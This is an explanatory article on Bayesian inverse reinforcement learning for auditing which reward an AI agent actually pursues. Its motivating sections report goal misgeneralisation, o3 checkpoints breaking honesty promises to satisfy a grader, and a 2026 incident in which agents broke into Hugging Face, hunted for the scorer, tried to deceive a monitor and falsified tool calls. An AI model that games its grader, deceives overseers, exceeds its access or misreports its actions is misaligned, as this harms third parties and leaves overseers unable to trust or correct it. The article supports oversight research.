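# Inferring an AI agent's reward function from its behaviour with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

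## What it means to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out which reward function would explain an agent's recorded behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation, higher for better. In ordinary reinforcement learning, developers choose the reward function, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent until its behaviour scores well. IRL reverses this by starting with the behaviour and inferring the reward. The Bayesian version, which Ramachandran and Amir set out in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), assigns a probability to every candidate reward function instead of picking one.

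Most of the literature calls the agent being observed the "expert", because early work often aimed to learn a skill from it. "Observed agent" is a better name when the agent is an AI system whose aims are in doubt. The person or program inferring the reward is then an auditor, whose task is to determine whether the reward behind the behaviour is the intended one.

### Environments, policies and values

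The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of an environment in which an agent acts step by step. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities T(s, a, s′) that give the chance of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function R. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Ramachandran and Amir attach rewards to states alone, while *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) also allows rewards that depend on the action or the next state.

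A policy π is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. The rule may be random. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from one run of the agent.

Rewards that arrive later count for less, by a factor of γ for each step of delay. The value of a state s under a policy π is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π:

V^π(s) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …], with s₀ = s.

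The Q-value applies to a single choice. The agent takes action a in state s, whatever π would have picked there, and follows π afterwards:

Q^π(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V^π(s′), summed over the possible next states s′.

Suppose a robot stands at a junction. Turning left brings it to a charger at the next step. Turning right brings it to an empty corridor and, one step later, to a shelf of parcels. The charger has reward 2, the shelf 3 and everything else 0, and the run ends when the robot reaches the charger or the shelf. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the Q-value of turning left is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and that of turning right is 0.81 × 3 = 2.43, so turning right is better. With γ = 0.5, the Q-values are 1.0 and 0.75, so turning left is better. Because the same reward can produce opposite behaviour, an auditor who infers a reward from behaviour must know or assume the discount factor.

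A policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, it picks an action with the highest Q-value. Inferring a reward from behaviour depends on this link between reward and action.

### The problem turned round

Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998. Ramachandran and Amir restate it as finding the reward function that an agent is optimising, given records of its behaviour over time and in varied circumstances, records of its sensory inputs, and a model of its environment. In terms of a Markov decision process (MDP), the auditor knows every component except the reward function, R.

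Two years later, Andrew Ng and Russell published the first algorithms for the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They suggested using it to acquire a skill from a demonstrator or to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. They first described the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Two of their three algorithms need the entire policy, but the third works from a finite set of trajectories, which is closer to what an auditor of a large AI system will have.

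Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal, so it fits anything an agent might do. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) credit Russell's 1998 paper with the observation that even perfect knowledge of optimal behaviour does not single out one reward. Ng and Russell used a rule of thumb to choose among the rewards that fit, preferring one that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from the alternatives.

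Inferring a reward is hard because the recorded data contain states, actions and next states but never a reward, as Kang (2026) points out in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*. Kang also shows that economists had already been working on the same problem, using "dynamic discrete choice" models. A labour economist, for example, uses such a model to infer the utility function behind workers' choices between job offers. Under standard assumptions about randomness in the choices, this model and a common form of inverse reinforcement learning imply exactly the same behaviour.

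### A distribution instead of a best guess

Ramachandran and Amir argued that a typical IRL problem doesn't contain enough information to determine a single reward function. In their example of a small MDP, the agent's preferred action in one state leads back to that state with probability 0.4 and to each of two other states with probability 0.3. The agent may prefer this action because it values any one of these three states. All three explanations are reasonable, but a method that returns only one doesn't show that the others are possible.

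The auditor can use Bayes' rule to consider all the candidate rewards together. The auditor gives each candidate a prior probability, multiplies it by the probability of the observed behaviour if that candidate were the agent's reward (the likelihood), and rescales the results to sum to one. These rescaled probabilities are the posterior.

Suppose the auditor of the robot at the junction starts with two equally likely candidates, a reward for parcels and a reward for charging. A robot with the parcel reward would turn right 90% of the time, and one with the charging reward 30% of the time. After one right turn, the probability of the parcel reward is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. After a second, it is 0.9. But suppose there is a third candidate, a reward for being in the corridor that leads to the shelf, which starts out as likely as the parcel reward and predicts right turns equally well.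 More right turns will make the charging reward less and less likely, but the parcel and corridor rewards will stay equally likely. An auditor who asked only for the best guess would get one of these two more or less arbitrarily, and wouldn't learn that the other was just as likely.

The Bayesian approach also works with partial records of behaviour and imperfect agents. Ramachandran and Amir first tested it on programs. Some had learned by Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which the researchers stopped before it reached the optimal policy. Others planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. In random MDPs of 10 to 1,000 states, the Bayesian estimates came substantially closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm. Ramachandran and Amir could check the estimates because they had generated the rewards themselves. An auditor of a trained system has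 no known rewards to check against, which is another reason to report uncertainty along with the estimate.

### Why ask, when the developers wrote the reward

The developers of an AI system can usually look up the reward they trained it on, but they still do not know what the system learned from it. Training favours any policy that scores well in the training environments, including one that pursues something that only coincides with the reward there. In the best-known case, described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a game-playing agent trained on levels where a coin was always at the far end, and afterwards it ran to the end even when the coin was elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) stresses that a system may pursue a different goal once conditions change even if the specification is correct and the feedback is accurate throughout.

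Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, note that a language model pursuing the grader's approval behaves identically to one pursuing the developers' aim whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To distinguish the two, they fine-tuned copies of the same model on synthetic documents that implied opposite grader preferences. They used checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one task, the model could finish only by breaking a promise of honesty. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when trained on documents implying that the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time when trained on documents implying that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Nobody could have inferred this sensitivity to the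 grader's preferences from the model's actions on ordinary tasks, where the grader and developers agree.

What agents were after became a practical question in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members from the evaluation organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presents their findings. About 700 agents had joined the attack. In a sample of 100 agents that joined in the peak hour, 97 showed an interest in the program that would score them, and 89 in task solutions or other agents' trajectories. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for around 60%, while finding solutions or trajectories, the more obvious motive, was the main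 one for roughly 30%.

METR's investigators had the agents' messages and written reasoning. They used AI analysts to read and classify more than a thousand very long transcripts, and did not use inverse reinforcement learning. The investigators warn that the analysts made errors and that there was no time to check the classification of motives in detail, so the percentages are rough.

The case still shows why it would have been hard to infer the agents' motives from their actions alone. Both motives led to the same break-in. The agents also acted on a false belief. They expected a scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify answers obtained by forbidden means, and they put enormous effort into deceiving it. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting answers they already had. An auditor who modelled the scoring as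 it really worked would have found no sensible reward to explain days of effort. Behaviour reflects what an agent believes as well as what it favours, which is why Russell's formulation included the agent's sensory inputs. The record of actions was also partly unreliable, since at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had falsified.

### Four things an agent might be said to optimise

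"What the agent optimises" can refer to the reward used in training, the reward that best explains the agent's behaviour, a goal represented inside the network, or what the designers intended. Papers do not always distinguish these four meanings. Bayesian IRL addresses only the reward that best explains the agent's behaviour.

Developers can inspect the training reward, which may be a formula, a test suite or a grading model. The designers' intention is what they hoped the training reward would capture. *CoinRun* (2023) merges the two by using the name "intended objective" for the reward that the agent was trained to maximise. This does little harm in a game where collecting the coin is the only goal, but it would mislead readers about the o3 checkpoints, because that experiment depends on a conflict between what the grader rewards and what the developers want.

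*CoinRun* calls the reward that best explains an agent's behaviour its "behavioral objective". The agent acts as if it were maximising this reward in both the training environments and new ones, but acts as if it were maximising the training reward only in the training environments. The definition concerns the agent's actions, not how its network produces them. A reward for reaching the end of the level therefore fits the coin-game agent's behaviour, even if its network contains only a habit of moving right.

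The claim that a network has an internal goal is a claim about its mechanism. Højmark and colleagues accept that a model can reliably earn high reward without any internal concept of reward, and they call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on beliefs about it. Evidence for such a claim has to come from changing the model's beliefs, as they did, or from examining its internal activations. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) discusses goal misgeneralisation under the heading of internally represented goals, but defines it only by behaviour, as a policy competently advancing some high-level goal other than the intended one. A reward inferred from actions can satisfy that definition without showing whether the network represents the goal.

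Keeping the terms separate also helps an auditor identify what went wrong. If the inferred reward matches the training reward but differs from what the developers intended, they probably specified the reward badly. If it differs from both, the agent probably generalised badly from a reward that may have been sound. These problems need different repairs, and developers could not choose the right one if they knew only that the agent "has the wrong goal".

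### Imitation and human feedback

Imitation learning starts from the same kind of recordings and produces a policy, which does in each state what the demonstrator did. Arora and Doshi, following Russell, explain that a reward carries over to new conditions better than a policy does. A slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the transitions, can make a copied policy useless, but the reward still applies and an agent can compute a new policy from it. Apprenticeship learning uses this advantage. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses IRL as a step towards performing the demonstrator's task, and gives driving as an example of a task whose reward is hard to write down. In a well-known application that Arora and Doshi describe, researchers inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of helicopter flight, then used reinforcement learning to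 teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

An auditor needs a compact account of what the observed agent's behaviour favours, in terms that someone can compare with the intended reward. A copy of the agent would be of little use, because the auditor can already run the original.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots, also involves learning a reward from choices, and the mathematics can look much the same. In RLHF, people compare a model's outputs, and developers fit a reward model that predicts which output people will prefer. They then train the chatbot to score well on it. An audit instead fits a reward function to the chatbot's own choices, so the function describes the chatbot rather than human preferences. The two functions can differ for the same system. For example, a reward model may score accurate answers highest while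 the chatbot's choices fit better with a reward for answers that sound confident.

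## From observed actions to a probability distribution over rewards

The auditor's data are a list O of state–action pairs, (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂), …, (s_k, a_k). To use Bayes' rule, the auditor needs a formula for the probability of this list under each candidate reward. Ramachandran and Amir derive one from two assumptions about the agent. The first is that the agent tries to maximise its total reward, so it does not, for example, take occasional random actions to explore. The second is that its policy is stationary, meaning that how it acts in a given state does not change over time or depend on what it saw and did earlier.

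Stationarity lets the auditor treat each choice as a separate piece of evidence. Given the reward, the choices are independent, and their probabilities multiply:

P(O | R) ∝ P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × … × P(a_k | s_k, R).

The full probability of the record also includes the probability of each transition between states. These transition probabilities depend on the environment, not the reward, so they are the same for every candidate reward and cancel out of the posterior (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024, *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

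An agent that is still learning while the auditor watches violates the stationarity assumption. A language model whose next action depends on its earlier messages satisfies the assumption only if the auditor includes those messages in the state.

### From reward to choice

The remaining step is to link the reward to a single choice. Let Q*(s, a; R) be the optimal Q-value, which is the Q-value under reward R when the policy followed after action a is optimal. In Ramachandran and Amir's model, the probability of an action grows exponentially with its optimal Q-value. In the form that is now standard,

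P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q*(s, a; R)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, a′; R)), summed over all actions a′ available in s.

An agent that chooses in this way is Boltzmann-rational. The rationality parameter β, which Ramachandran and Amir write as α, represents the auditor's confidence that the agent picks actions of high value. Multiplying by the prior gives the posterior:

The posterior probability of a reward function R, given the observed choices O, satisfies P(R | O) ∝ P(R) × Π [exp(β Q*(sᵢ, aᵢ; R)) / Σ exp(β Q*(sᵢ, a′; R))], where the product runs over the k observed choices and the sum runs over the actions a′ available in state sᵢ.

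Only the gaps between Q-values affect the action probabilities, because adding the same amount to every Q-value in a state multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. A reward gains probability when the chosen actions have higher Q-values under that reward than the alternatives. The robot at the junction had Q-values of 1.8 for turning left and 2.43 for turning right. With β = 1, the gap of 0.63 means it turns right about 65% of the time.

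The formula also shows why more data may not distinguish between rival explanations such as those in Ramachandran and Amir's four-state example. In state s₁ of that example, the agent prefers action a₁, which can lead back to s₁ or on to s₂ or s₃. Let R₁, R₂ and R₃ be rewards that give a high value to s₁, s₂ and s₃ respectively and low values elsewhere. All three make a₁ the better action in s₁. Multiplying a reward by a positive number multiplies its Q-value gaps by that number, so the auditor can scale the three rewards until they have the same gap in s₁. The scaled rewards then assign the same probabilities to the agent's choices in s₁. However often the auditor observes the agent in that state, the ratios between the three rewards' posterior probabilities stay the same as in the prior.

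### The denominator that the 2007 paper left out

The posterior printed in Ramachandran and Amir's paper differs from the one above. They write the likelihood as exp(β Σ Q*(sᵢ, aᵢ; R)) / Z, call Z "the appropriate normalizing constant", and merge it into a single constant for the whole posterior. But Z contains the sums over alternative actions, so it changes with the reward. Their sampling algorithm compares the posterior at two rewards at a time, which cancels any constant factor but not Z, so they cannot safely ignore it.

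Without the denominator, a reward becomes more probable when it gives the chosen actions higher Q-values, even if it gives the alternatives higher values still. Suppose the auditor compares the junction robot's reward (2 for the charger, 3 for the shelf) with one that gives 10 for either. Under the second reward, the Q-values are 9 for left and 8.1 for right, so with β = 1 the robot would turn right only 29% of the time. If the auditor sees one right turn, the normalised formula favours the first reward by 2.3 to 1, but the printed formula, which lacks the denominator, favours the second by about 290 to 1.

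With a uniform prior, the printed posterior peaks at a reward of Rmax in every state, whatever the agent did. This constant reward gives every action a Q-value of Rmax/(1 − γ), which is the highest possible when no state's reward can exceed Rmax. The most probable explanation of any behaviour would then be that the agent is indifferent between its actions.

Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, worked out when it is safe to ignore the denominator. Their model assigns probabilities to whole trajectories, but here too the denominator must be equal for all candidate rewards. When the reward is a weighted sum of features and the weight vector has length one, this happens only if the feature totals of the possible trajectories form a sphere centred on zero, a condition few real tasks meet.

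They illustrate the error with a robot that learns from one demonstration whether to hold a cup horizontally or vertically. Their "horizontal" reward ranges from about −13 to −5 and their "vertical" reward from about −1.6 to 0. Suppose the demonstrator holds the cup perfectly horizontally, β = 1, and both rewards start out equally likely. The probability of the horizontal reward is then 95% with the exact denominator but 3% without it, because even a perfect horizontal demonstration scores lower on the horizontal reward than on the vertical one. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes the denominator as a form of calibration, because it removes the advantage of rewards that raise the score of every trajectory.

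Later papers generally include the denominator and cite Ramachandran and Amir for the model. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim) and *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) both do this. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) calls the normalised version the standard model. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* instead uses the 2007 formula as printed, and describes its exponential term as ad hoc and probably the weakest point of the approach.

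In their 2007 experiments on random MDPs, Ramachandran and Amir drew the true rewards from a Gaussian distribution but inferred them using a uniform prior. The half-trained agents and short-sighted planners were not exactly Boltzmann-rational, so they did not fully match the model. The method still estimated rewards better than Ng and Russell's algorithm, and its policies lost less value under the true reward. In a 16-state MDP, the sampled rewards also lay close to the set of generated rewards that had led to the same trajectory.

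These results are hard to reconcile with the printed posterior, which should have pushed the samples towards the highest rewards allowed. Perhaps the programs included the denominator, or β and the reward limit were small enough to weaken this effect. We can't tell which from the paper, so its experiments are better read as early evidence for the general idea than as a test of the formula.

### What a prior says about the agent

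Most of Ramachandran and Amir's priors treat the rewards of different states as independent, so learning one state's reward gives no information about another's.

A uniform prior between −Rmax and Rmax expresses ignorance of everything about the rewards except their range. Ramachandran and Amir also suggest dropping the range and setting P(R) = 1 for every possible reward. This prior is "improper", meaning that it does not sum to one. Statisticians often accept an improper prior if the posterior sums to one, but here the posterior doesn't. Adding the same number to the reward of every state leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so the posterior stays equally high along an infinitely long line of rewards. An auditor who uses the normalised likelihood therefore needs a prior that limits the rewards in some way.

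Gaussian and Laplacian priors represent the belief that most states matter little to the agent. The Gaussian density falls with the square of the reward, exp(−r²/2σ²), and the Laplacian density with its absolute size, exp(−|r|/2σ). The priors can therefore rank two explanations differently even if both fit the behaviour equally well. If one explanation gives a single state a reward of 4 and the other gives each of four states a reward of 1, the squares add up to 16 and 4, so the Gaussian prior favours the explanation that spreads the reward out. The absolute values add up to 4 in both cases, so the Laplacian prior gives both the same density. The Laplacian prior suits an auditor who thinks the agent may care a great deal about a few things and not at all about the rest. Ramachandran and Amir also state that Ng and Russell's original algorithm returns the MAP estimate under a Laplacian prior,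 provided that the auditor knows the agent's whole policy and the policy is optimal.

The Beta prior is meant for planning problems, in which a few goal states have high rewards and most others have low ones. It puts most of its probability near the two ends of the reward range and little in the middle. But the version in the paper is symmetric, so each state is as likely to have a high reward as a low one. To reflect a belief that goals are rare, an auditor would need an asymmetric Beta distribution with more weight at the low end.

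The last of these priors comes from the Ising model, which physicists use to describe magnets, and it drops the independence assumption. Ramachandran and Amir applied it to adventure games in which an agent explores a dungeon for treasure. Each state is a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has the key and whether the door is locked. States that differ in only one fact are neighbours, and they probably have similar rewards: once the agent has the treasure, it hardly matters whether the door is locked. The prior is

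P(R) ∝ exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s)),

where the first sum runs over pairs of neighbours and the second over all states. J sets how strongly neighbouring rewards are linked, and H tilts all rewards up or down. With the signs as printed, J must be negative for neighbours to have similar rewards. In these games the Ising prior gave significantly more accurate rewards than the uninformed priors did.

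### The mean reward and its uses

Once the auditor has a posterior, they may want to reduce it to a single reward. The mean minimises the expected squared error, and the median minimises the expected absolute error. Ramachandran and Amir give a further argument for the mean in apprenticeship learning, where the learner wants a policy π that does well under the demonstrator's unknown reward. They measure its loss in each state as V*(s, R) − V^π(s, R), the value of the best policy for the true reward minus the value of π. They prove in Theorem 3 that the policy with the lowest expected loss is optimal for the mean reward.

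The proof uses the fact that the value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward. If T^π is the matrix of transition probabilities under π, then V^π = (I − γT^π)⁻¹R. Each state's value is therefore a weighted sum of rewards, with weights that depend on the policy and not on the reward. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so the expected value of π over the posterior equals its value under the mean reward. An optimal policy for the mean reward therefore maximises expected value in every state. The loss also includes V*(s, R), but this term does not depend on π, so maximising expected value is the same as minimising expected loss.

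Ramachandran and Amir state the theorem for every way of combining the losses of different states (every "p-norm"), but their argument holds only when the losses are added up. Suppose two rewards are equally likely, and the learner must choose x or y in each of two states. In either state, the learner loses 1 by choosing x under the first reward, or by choosing y under the second. A learner that picks x in one state and y in the other always loses 1 in total. A learner that picks x in both loses 2 half the time and nothing otherwise. Both have an expected total loss of 1, but the expected value of the larger of the two states' losses is 1 for the first learner and 0.5 for the second. A tiny change in the rewards could make the first learner's policy optimal for the mean reward, although it does much worse when judged by the larger loss.

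In an audit, unlike in apprenticeship, it matters whether the mean reward is itself a plausible explanation of the demonstrator's behaviour. In the four-state example, suppose that R₁, R₂ and R₃ each give a reward of 1 to a different state and 0 to the others, and that each has a posterior probability of one third. The mean reward then gives 1/3 to each of those three states, which matches none of the candidates. If s₃ is a state in which the agent has switched off its monitoring, an auditor who reports the mean will say that the agent values this outcome mildly, when there is a one-in-three chance that the agent values nothing else.

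The posterior mean reward can even contradict the observed behaviour. Choi and Kim show this with five states in a row. One action moves the agent right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns it to the leftmost state. The true rewards are 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 between them. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy is to try to move right in every state. Choi and Kim supplied the optimal action for every state, treated the three middle rewards as known and centred the prior on the true values of the other two. An agent optimising the resulting mean reward would still choose the return action in the leftmost state. With a uniform prior, it would choose wrongly in two states. The MAP estimate gave the correct policy in both cases.

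The posterior mean can be a reward under which the observed policy is not optimal. The rewards that make a given policy optimal satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so an average of such rewards also satisfies them. But a Boltzmann-rational agent sometimes makes mistakes, so the posterior also gives some probability to rewards under which the observed actions were mistakes, and including these in the average can make it violate the inequalities. Choi and Kim conclude that the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the better summary. Ramachandran and Amir had preferred the mean because a posterior with several peaks has no single representative peak. Both objections are sound, and they give an auditor reason to report the separate peaks with their probabilities.

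### Three ways to connect reward and behaviour

Boltzmann choice on optimal Q-values describes an agent that knows exactly what each action is worth if it behaves perfectly afterwards. But the agent chooses imperfectly at every step, and it doesn't account for its own future mistakes when it values actions.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assign probabilities to whole trajectories instead. If φ(ξ) is the total of each feature along trajectory ξ and w is the vector of reward weights, then

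P(ξ | w) = exp(w·φ(ξ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) sums exp(w·φ(ξ′)) over all possible trajectories ξ′.

The formula comes from the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the most random distribution among those that match the average feature totals in the data. This avoids adding preferences that the data do not require. The formula describes an agent that compares complete plans, where plans with equal reward are equally likely and a plan's probability increases exponentially with its reward.

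Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good routes from A to B. One splits off at the first junction, and the other two separate later. In the trajectory model, each route has a probability of one third. An agent that makes Boltzmann choices step by step takes the first route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, because the first junction offers two equally good options. On the way back, the agent reaches the junctions in a different order, so its step-by-step probabilities change. An auditor who uses the step-by-step model for an agent that compares whole routes could mistake the difference between the two models' probabilities for a preference.

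The two models' results were closer on real data. Ziebart and colleagues fitted both to trips by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and tested them on 7,403 other trips. The trajectory model's most likely route covered 78.8% of the distance the drivers travelled, against 77.3% for the step-by-step model, a small but statistically significant difference.

The trajectory model can overvalue gambles when transitions are random. Ziebart and colleagues multiply each trajectory's weight by the probabilities of its transitions, which they present as an approximation for environments where randomness has little effect on behaviour. Suppose an agent can take a certain reward of 1 or a gamble that pays 3 or −3 with equal chances. The gamble is worth 0 on average, but its weight is ½e³ + ½e⁻³ ≈ 10.1, against e¹ ≈ 2.7 for the certain reward, so in this model the agent gambles 79% of the time. *Reinforcement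 Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) attributes the problem to the agent's assumption that it has some influence over the dynamics of its environment, as if it could make the gamble pay off. The problem does not arise in deterministic environments, such as the grid where Shah, Lisowska and colleagues use the same formula to separate agents with different preferences (*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, 2026).

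Maximum causal entropy removes the bias by counting only the randomness in the agent's own choices, given what it knows at the time. The stationary version, which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) credits to Bloem and Bambos, uses "soft" values. With β written in, they are

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s, a)), summed over the actions a

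P(a | s) = exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))).

The agent now averages over the possible next states, so with β = 1 it takes the gamble 27% of the time. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this agent as maximising its reward plus a bonus for randomising between actions. The last formula has the same form as Boltzmann choice, but the Q-values are different. The Boltzmann agent plans as though it will act perfectly from now on, whereas this agent plans on the assumption that it will keep randomising, and so gives extra value to states that leave it several good options. In the example of the three routes, the bonus makes the branch with two routes twice as likely as the branch with one, so each route again has a probability of one third. Gleave and Toyer show that the causal and original models coincide in any deterministic environment.

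For an agent that produces finished outputs, such as a chatbot answering a question, the auditor may have no useful model of states and transitions. The data may instead be pairs of outputs, with a record of which one the agent chose. If only two options exist, the exponential formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y₁ chosen over y₂) = exp(βR(y₁)) / (exp(βR(y₁)) + exp(βR(y₂))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(y₁) − R(y₂)))).

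In this model, the agent's choice depends only on a noisy comparison of the two outputs' rewards. With β = 1, it picks the better output 73% of the time when the rewards differ by 1 and 88% of the time when they differ by 2. The auditor can compute the denominator exactly because it has only two terms. The auditor also doesn't have to solve a planning problem, whereas the other models require a new set of Q-values or a sum over trajectories for each candidate reward. However, the auditor learns only about the differences in reward between the outputs compared.

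Bajgar, Abate and colleagues mention other possible models of the agent: one in which it acts rationally except for occasional lapses, and others in which it is systematically irrational. Each gives a different likelihood, but the rest of the Bayesian calculation stays the same.

### The meaning of β

At β = 0, the agent is equally likely to choose any option, so its behaviour provides no information about the reward. As β grows without limit, the agent chooses only the best options. Between these extremes, β determines how strongly a mistake counts as evidence against a reward. If the junction robot has rewards of 2 for the charger and 3 for the shelf, it turns left 35% of the time with β = 1 and about once in 550 turns with β = 10. An auditor who assumes β = 10 and sees a single left turn will take it as strong evidence against the true reward. If the auditor assumes an infinite β, that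 left turn rules out the true reward permanently.

In all of these models, β also trades off against the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies every Q-value by ten, and dividing β by ten then restores the original choice probabilities. Rewards of 2 and 3 with β = 1 and rewards of 20 and 30 with β = 0.1 both make the robot turn right 65% of the time. Behaviour determines only the product of β and the reward scale, so the auditor cannot distinguish an agent that has strong preferences but chooses carelessly from one that has weak preferences but chooses carefully.

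If β stays fixed while all the rewards become k times smaller, the posterior changes, because the model then describes an agent that chooses k times less sharply and the same observations carry less evidence. Ramachandran and Amir overlook this. Their proof that the sampler works quickly requires the maximum reward to shrink as the number of states grows. They say that this is no real restriction because rescaling the rewards afterwards leaves the optimal policy unchanged, which is true, but they don't account for the change in the posterior.

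The auditor has to settle the scale by convention. One option is to fix β, usually at 1, so that more consistent choices lead to larger inferred rewards. Another is to fix the size of the reward weights, for example by requiring the vector w to have length one, and estimate β. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* puts a Gamma prior, which covers only positive numbers, on β and infers it together with the reward. The prior on rewards then helps set the scale. With a Gaussian prior of standard deviation σ centred on zero, doubling β has the same effect on the predicted choices as doubling σ, so an auditor who sets both is making a single assumption about how consistent the agent's behaviour is likely to be. The absolute size of an inferred reward therefore means little by itself. Ratios between the weights within one reward do not depend on the convention, and neither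 do the choice probabilities computed from the reward and its β.

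## The assumption that reward is a weighted sum of features

The robot at the junction has so few states that an auditor could infer a separate reward for each one. A grid of 100 by 100 cells would need 10,000 rewards, and the auditor would learn very little about the cells the agent never came near. The usual remedy is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a short list of measured properties, called features:

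R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_dφ_d(s).

Here φ(s) is the vector of d feature values for state s, and w is the vector of reward weights. Features can also describe an action, or a finished output such as a chatbot's answer. The auditor computes φ and infers w. With five features, there are five unknowns instead of 10,000, and a choice in one corner of the grid is evidence about the reward everywhere else the same features occur.

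### Value is a weighted sum too

Putting this reward into the definition of value gives

V^π(s) = E[w·φ(s₀) + γw·φ(s₁) + …] = w·E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + …] = w·μ^π(s).

The weights come out of the expectation because they are the same at every step. The vector μ^π(s) holds the agent's "feature expectations", the discounted total of each feature that it can expect if it starts in s and follows π. Similarly, Q^π(s, a) = w·ψ^π(s, a), where ψ^π(s, a) holds the expected totals when the agent takes action a in s and then follows π. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, call ψ the "successor features" and stress that they separate the environment from the reward, because ψ depends on the transitions and the policy, and only w depends on the reward.

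In the example of the robot at the junction, one feature marks the charger and the other marks the shelf, with weights 2 and 3. At γ = 0.9, the discounted feature totals are (0.9, 0) for turning left and (0, 0.81) for turning right, so the Q-values are 1.8 and 2.43, as before. To try weights of 1 and 1, the auditor applies them to the same totals and gets Q-values of 0.9 and 0.81.

This shortcut works only while the policy stays fixed. The Boltzmann model uses optimal Q-values, and the optimal policy changes with w, so the auditor generally has to plan again for each candidate w. Q*(s, a) is the maximum of w·ψ^π(s, a) over all policies π, so it is piecewise linear in w. If the agent instead chooses between two finished outputs, the difference in reward is w·(φ(y₁) − φ(y₂)), which is linear in w.

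Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses this to guarantee that its algorithm performs nearly as well as the demonstrator, even though it may never recover the demonstrator's reward. This is enough for training an apprentice but not for auditing an agent, which requires knowing the reward itself.

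### What the assumption claims

The assumption restricts only the reward, so the policy can still be complicated. For example, a chess program's reward could have a single feature, whether the program has won, while its policy is very complicated. Complicated behaviour is therefore no evidence against a simple weighted sum.

Any reward function over a finite number of states can also be written as a weighted sum of features, given enough of them. If each state has its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, the weights are the rewards. Barreto and colleagues call the linear form "not restrictive" for a similar reason, since the reward itself could be one of the features. *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) describes the same form as a practical limitation. Both are right, because Barreto and colleagues allow any features, whereas *Successor Feature Representations* is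 concerned with what a given set can express. An auditor has to choose the features before fitting anything, and from then on assumes that nothing else affects the reward and that each feature's contribution does not depend on the values of the others.

### A feature missing from the list

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) studied a robot arm that infers how a person wants it to carry a cup. The robot's reward function had three features: efficiency of movement, distance from the table and closeness to a laptop. They fixed the length of the weight vector at one and inferred β along with the weights. When a simulated trajectory was optimal for keeping the cup near the table, the posterior put most of its probability on the right weights and the highest β. A real person's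 less exact demonstration gave the right weights with a lower β. The last trajectory was optimal for keeping the cup away from the person's body, which was not one of the three features. The posterior then spread almost evenly over all the weight vectors, at the lowest values of β.

An auditor can look for the same signal if β is allowed to fall. If the auditor fixes β and leaves the length of w free, the weights shrink towards zero instead. If the auditor fixes both, the posterior can only favour the listed reward that fits best, even if that fit is poor.

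A low β could also mean that the agent chooses carelessly. An auditor can often tell which explanation is right by running the AI system many times from the same state. A careless agent will vary its choices, while an agent that pursues an unlisted feature may make the same choice every time, even though the fitted model predicts nearly random choices.

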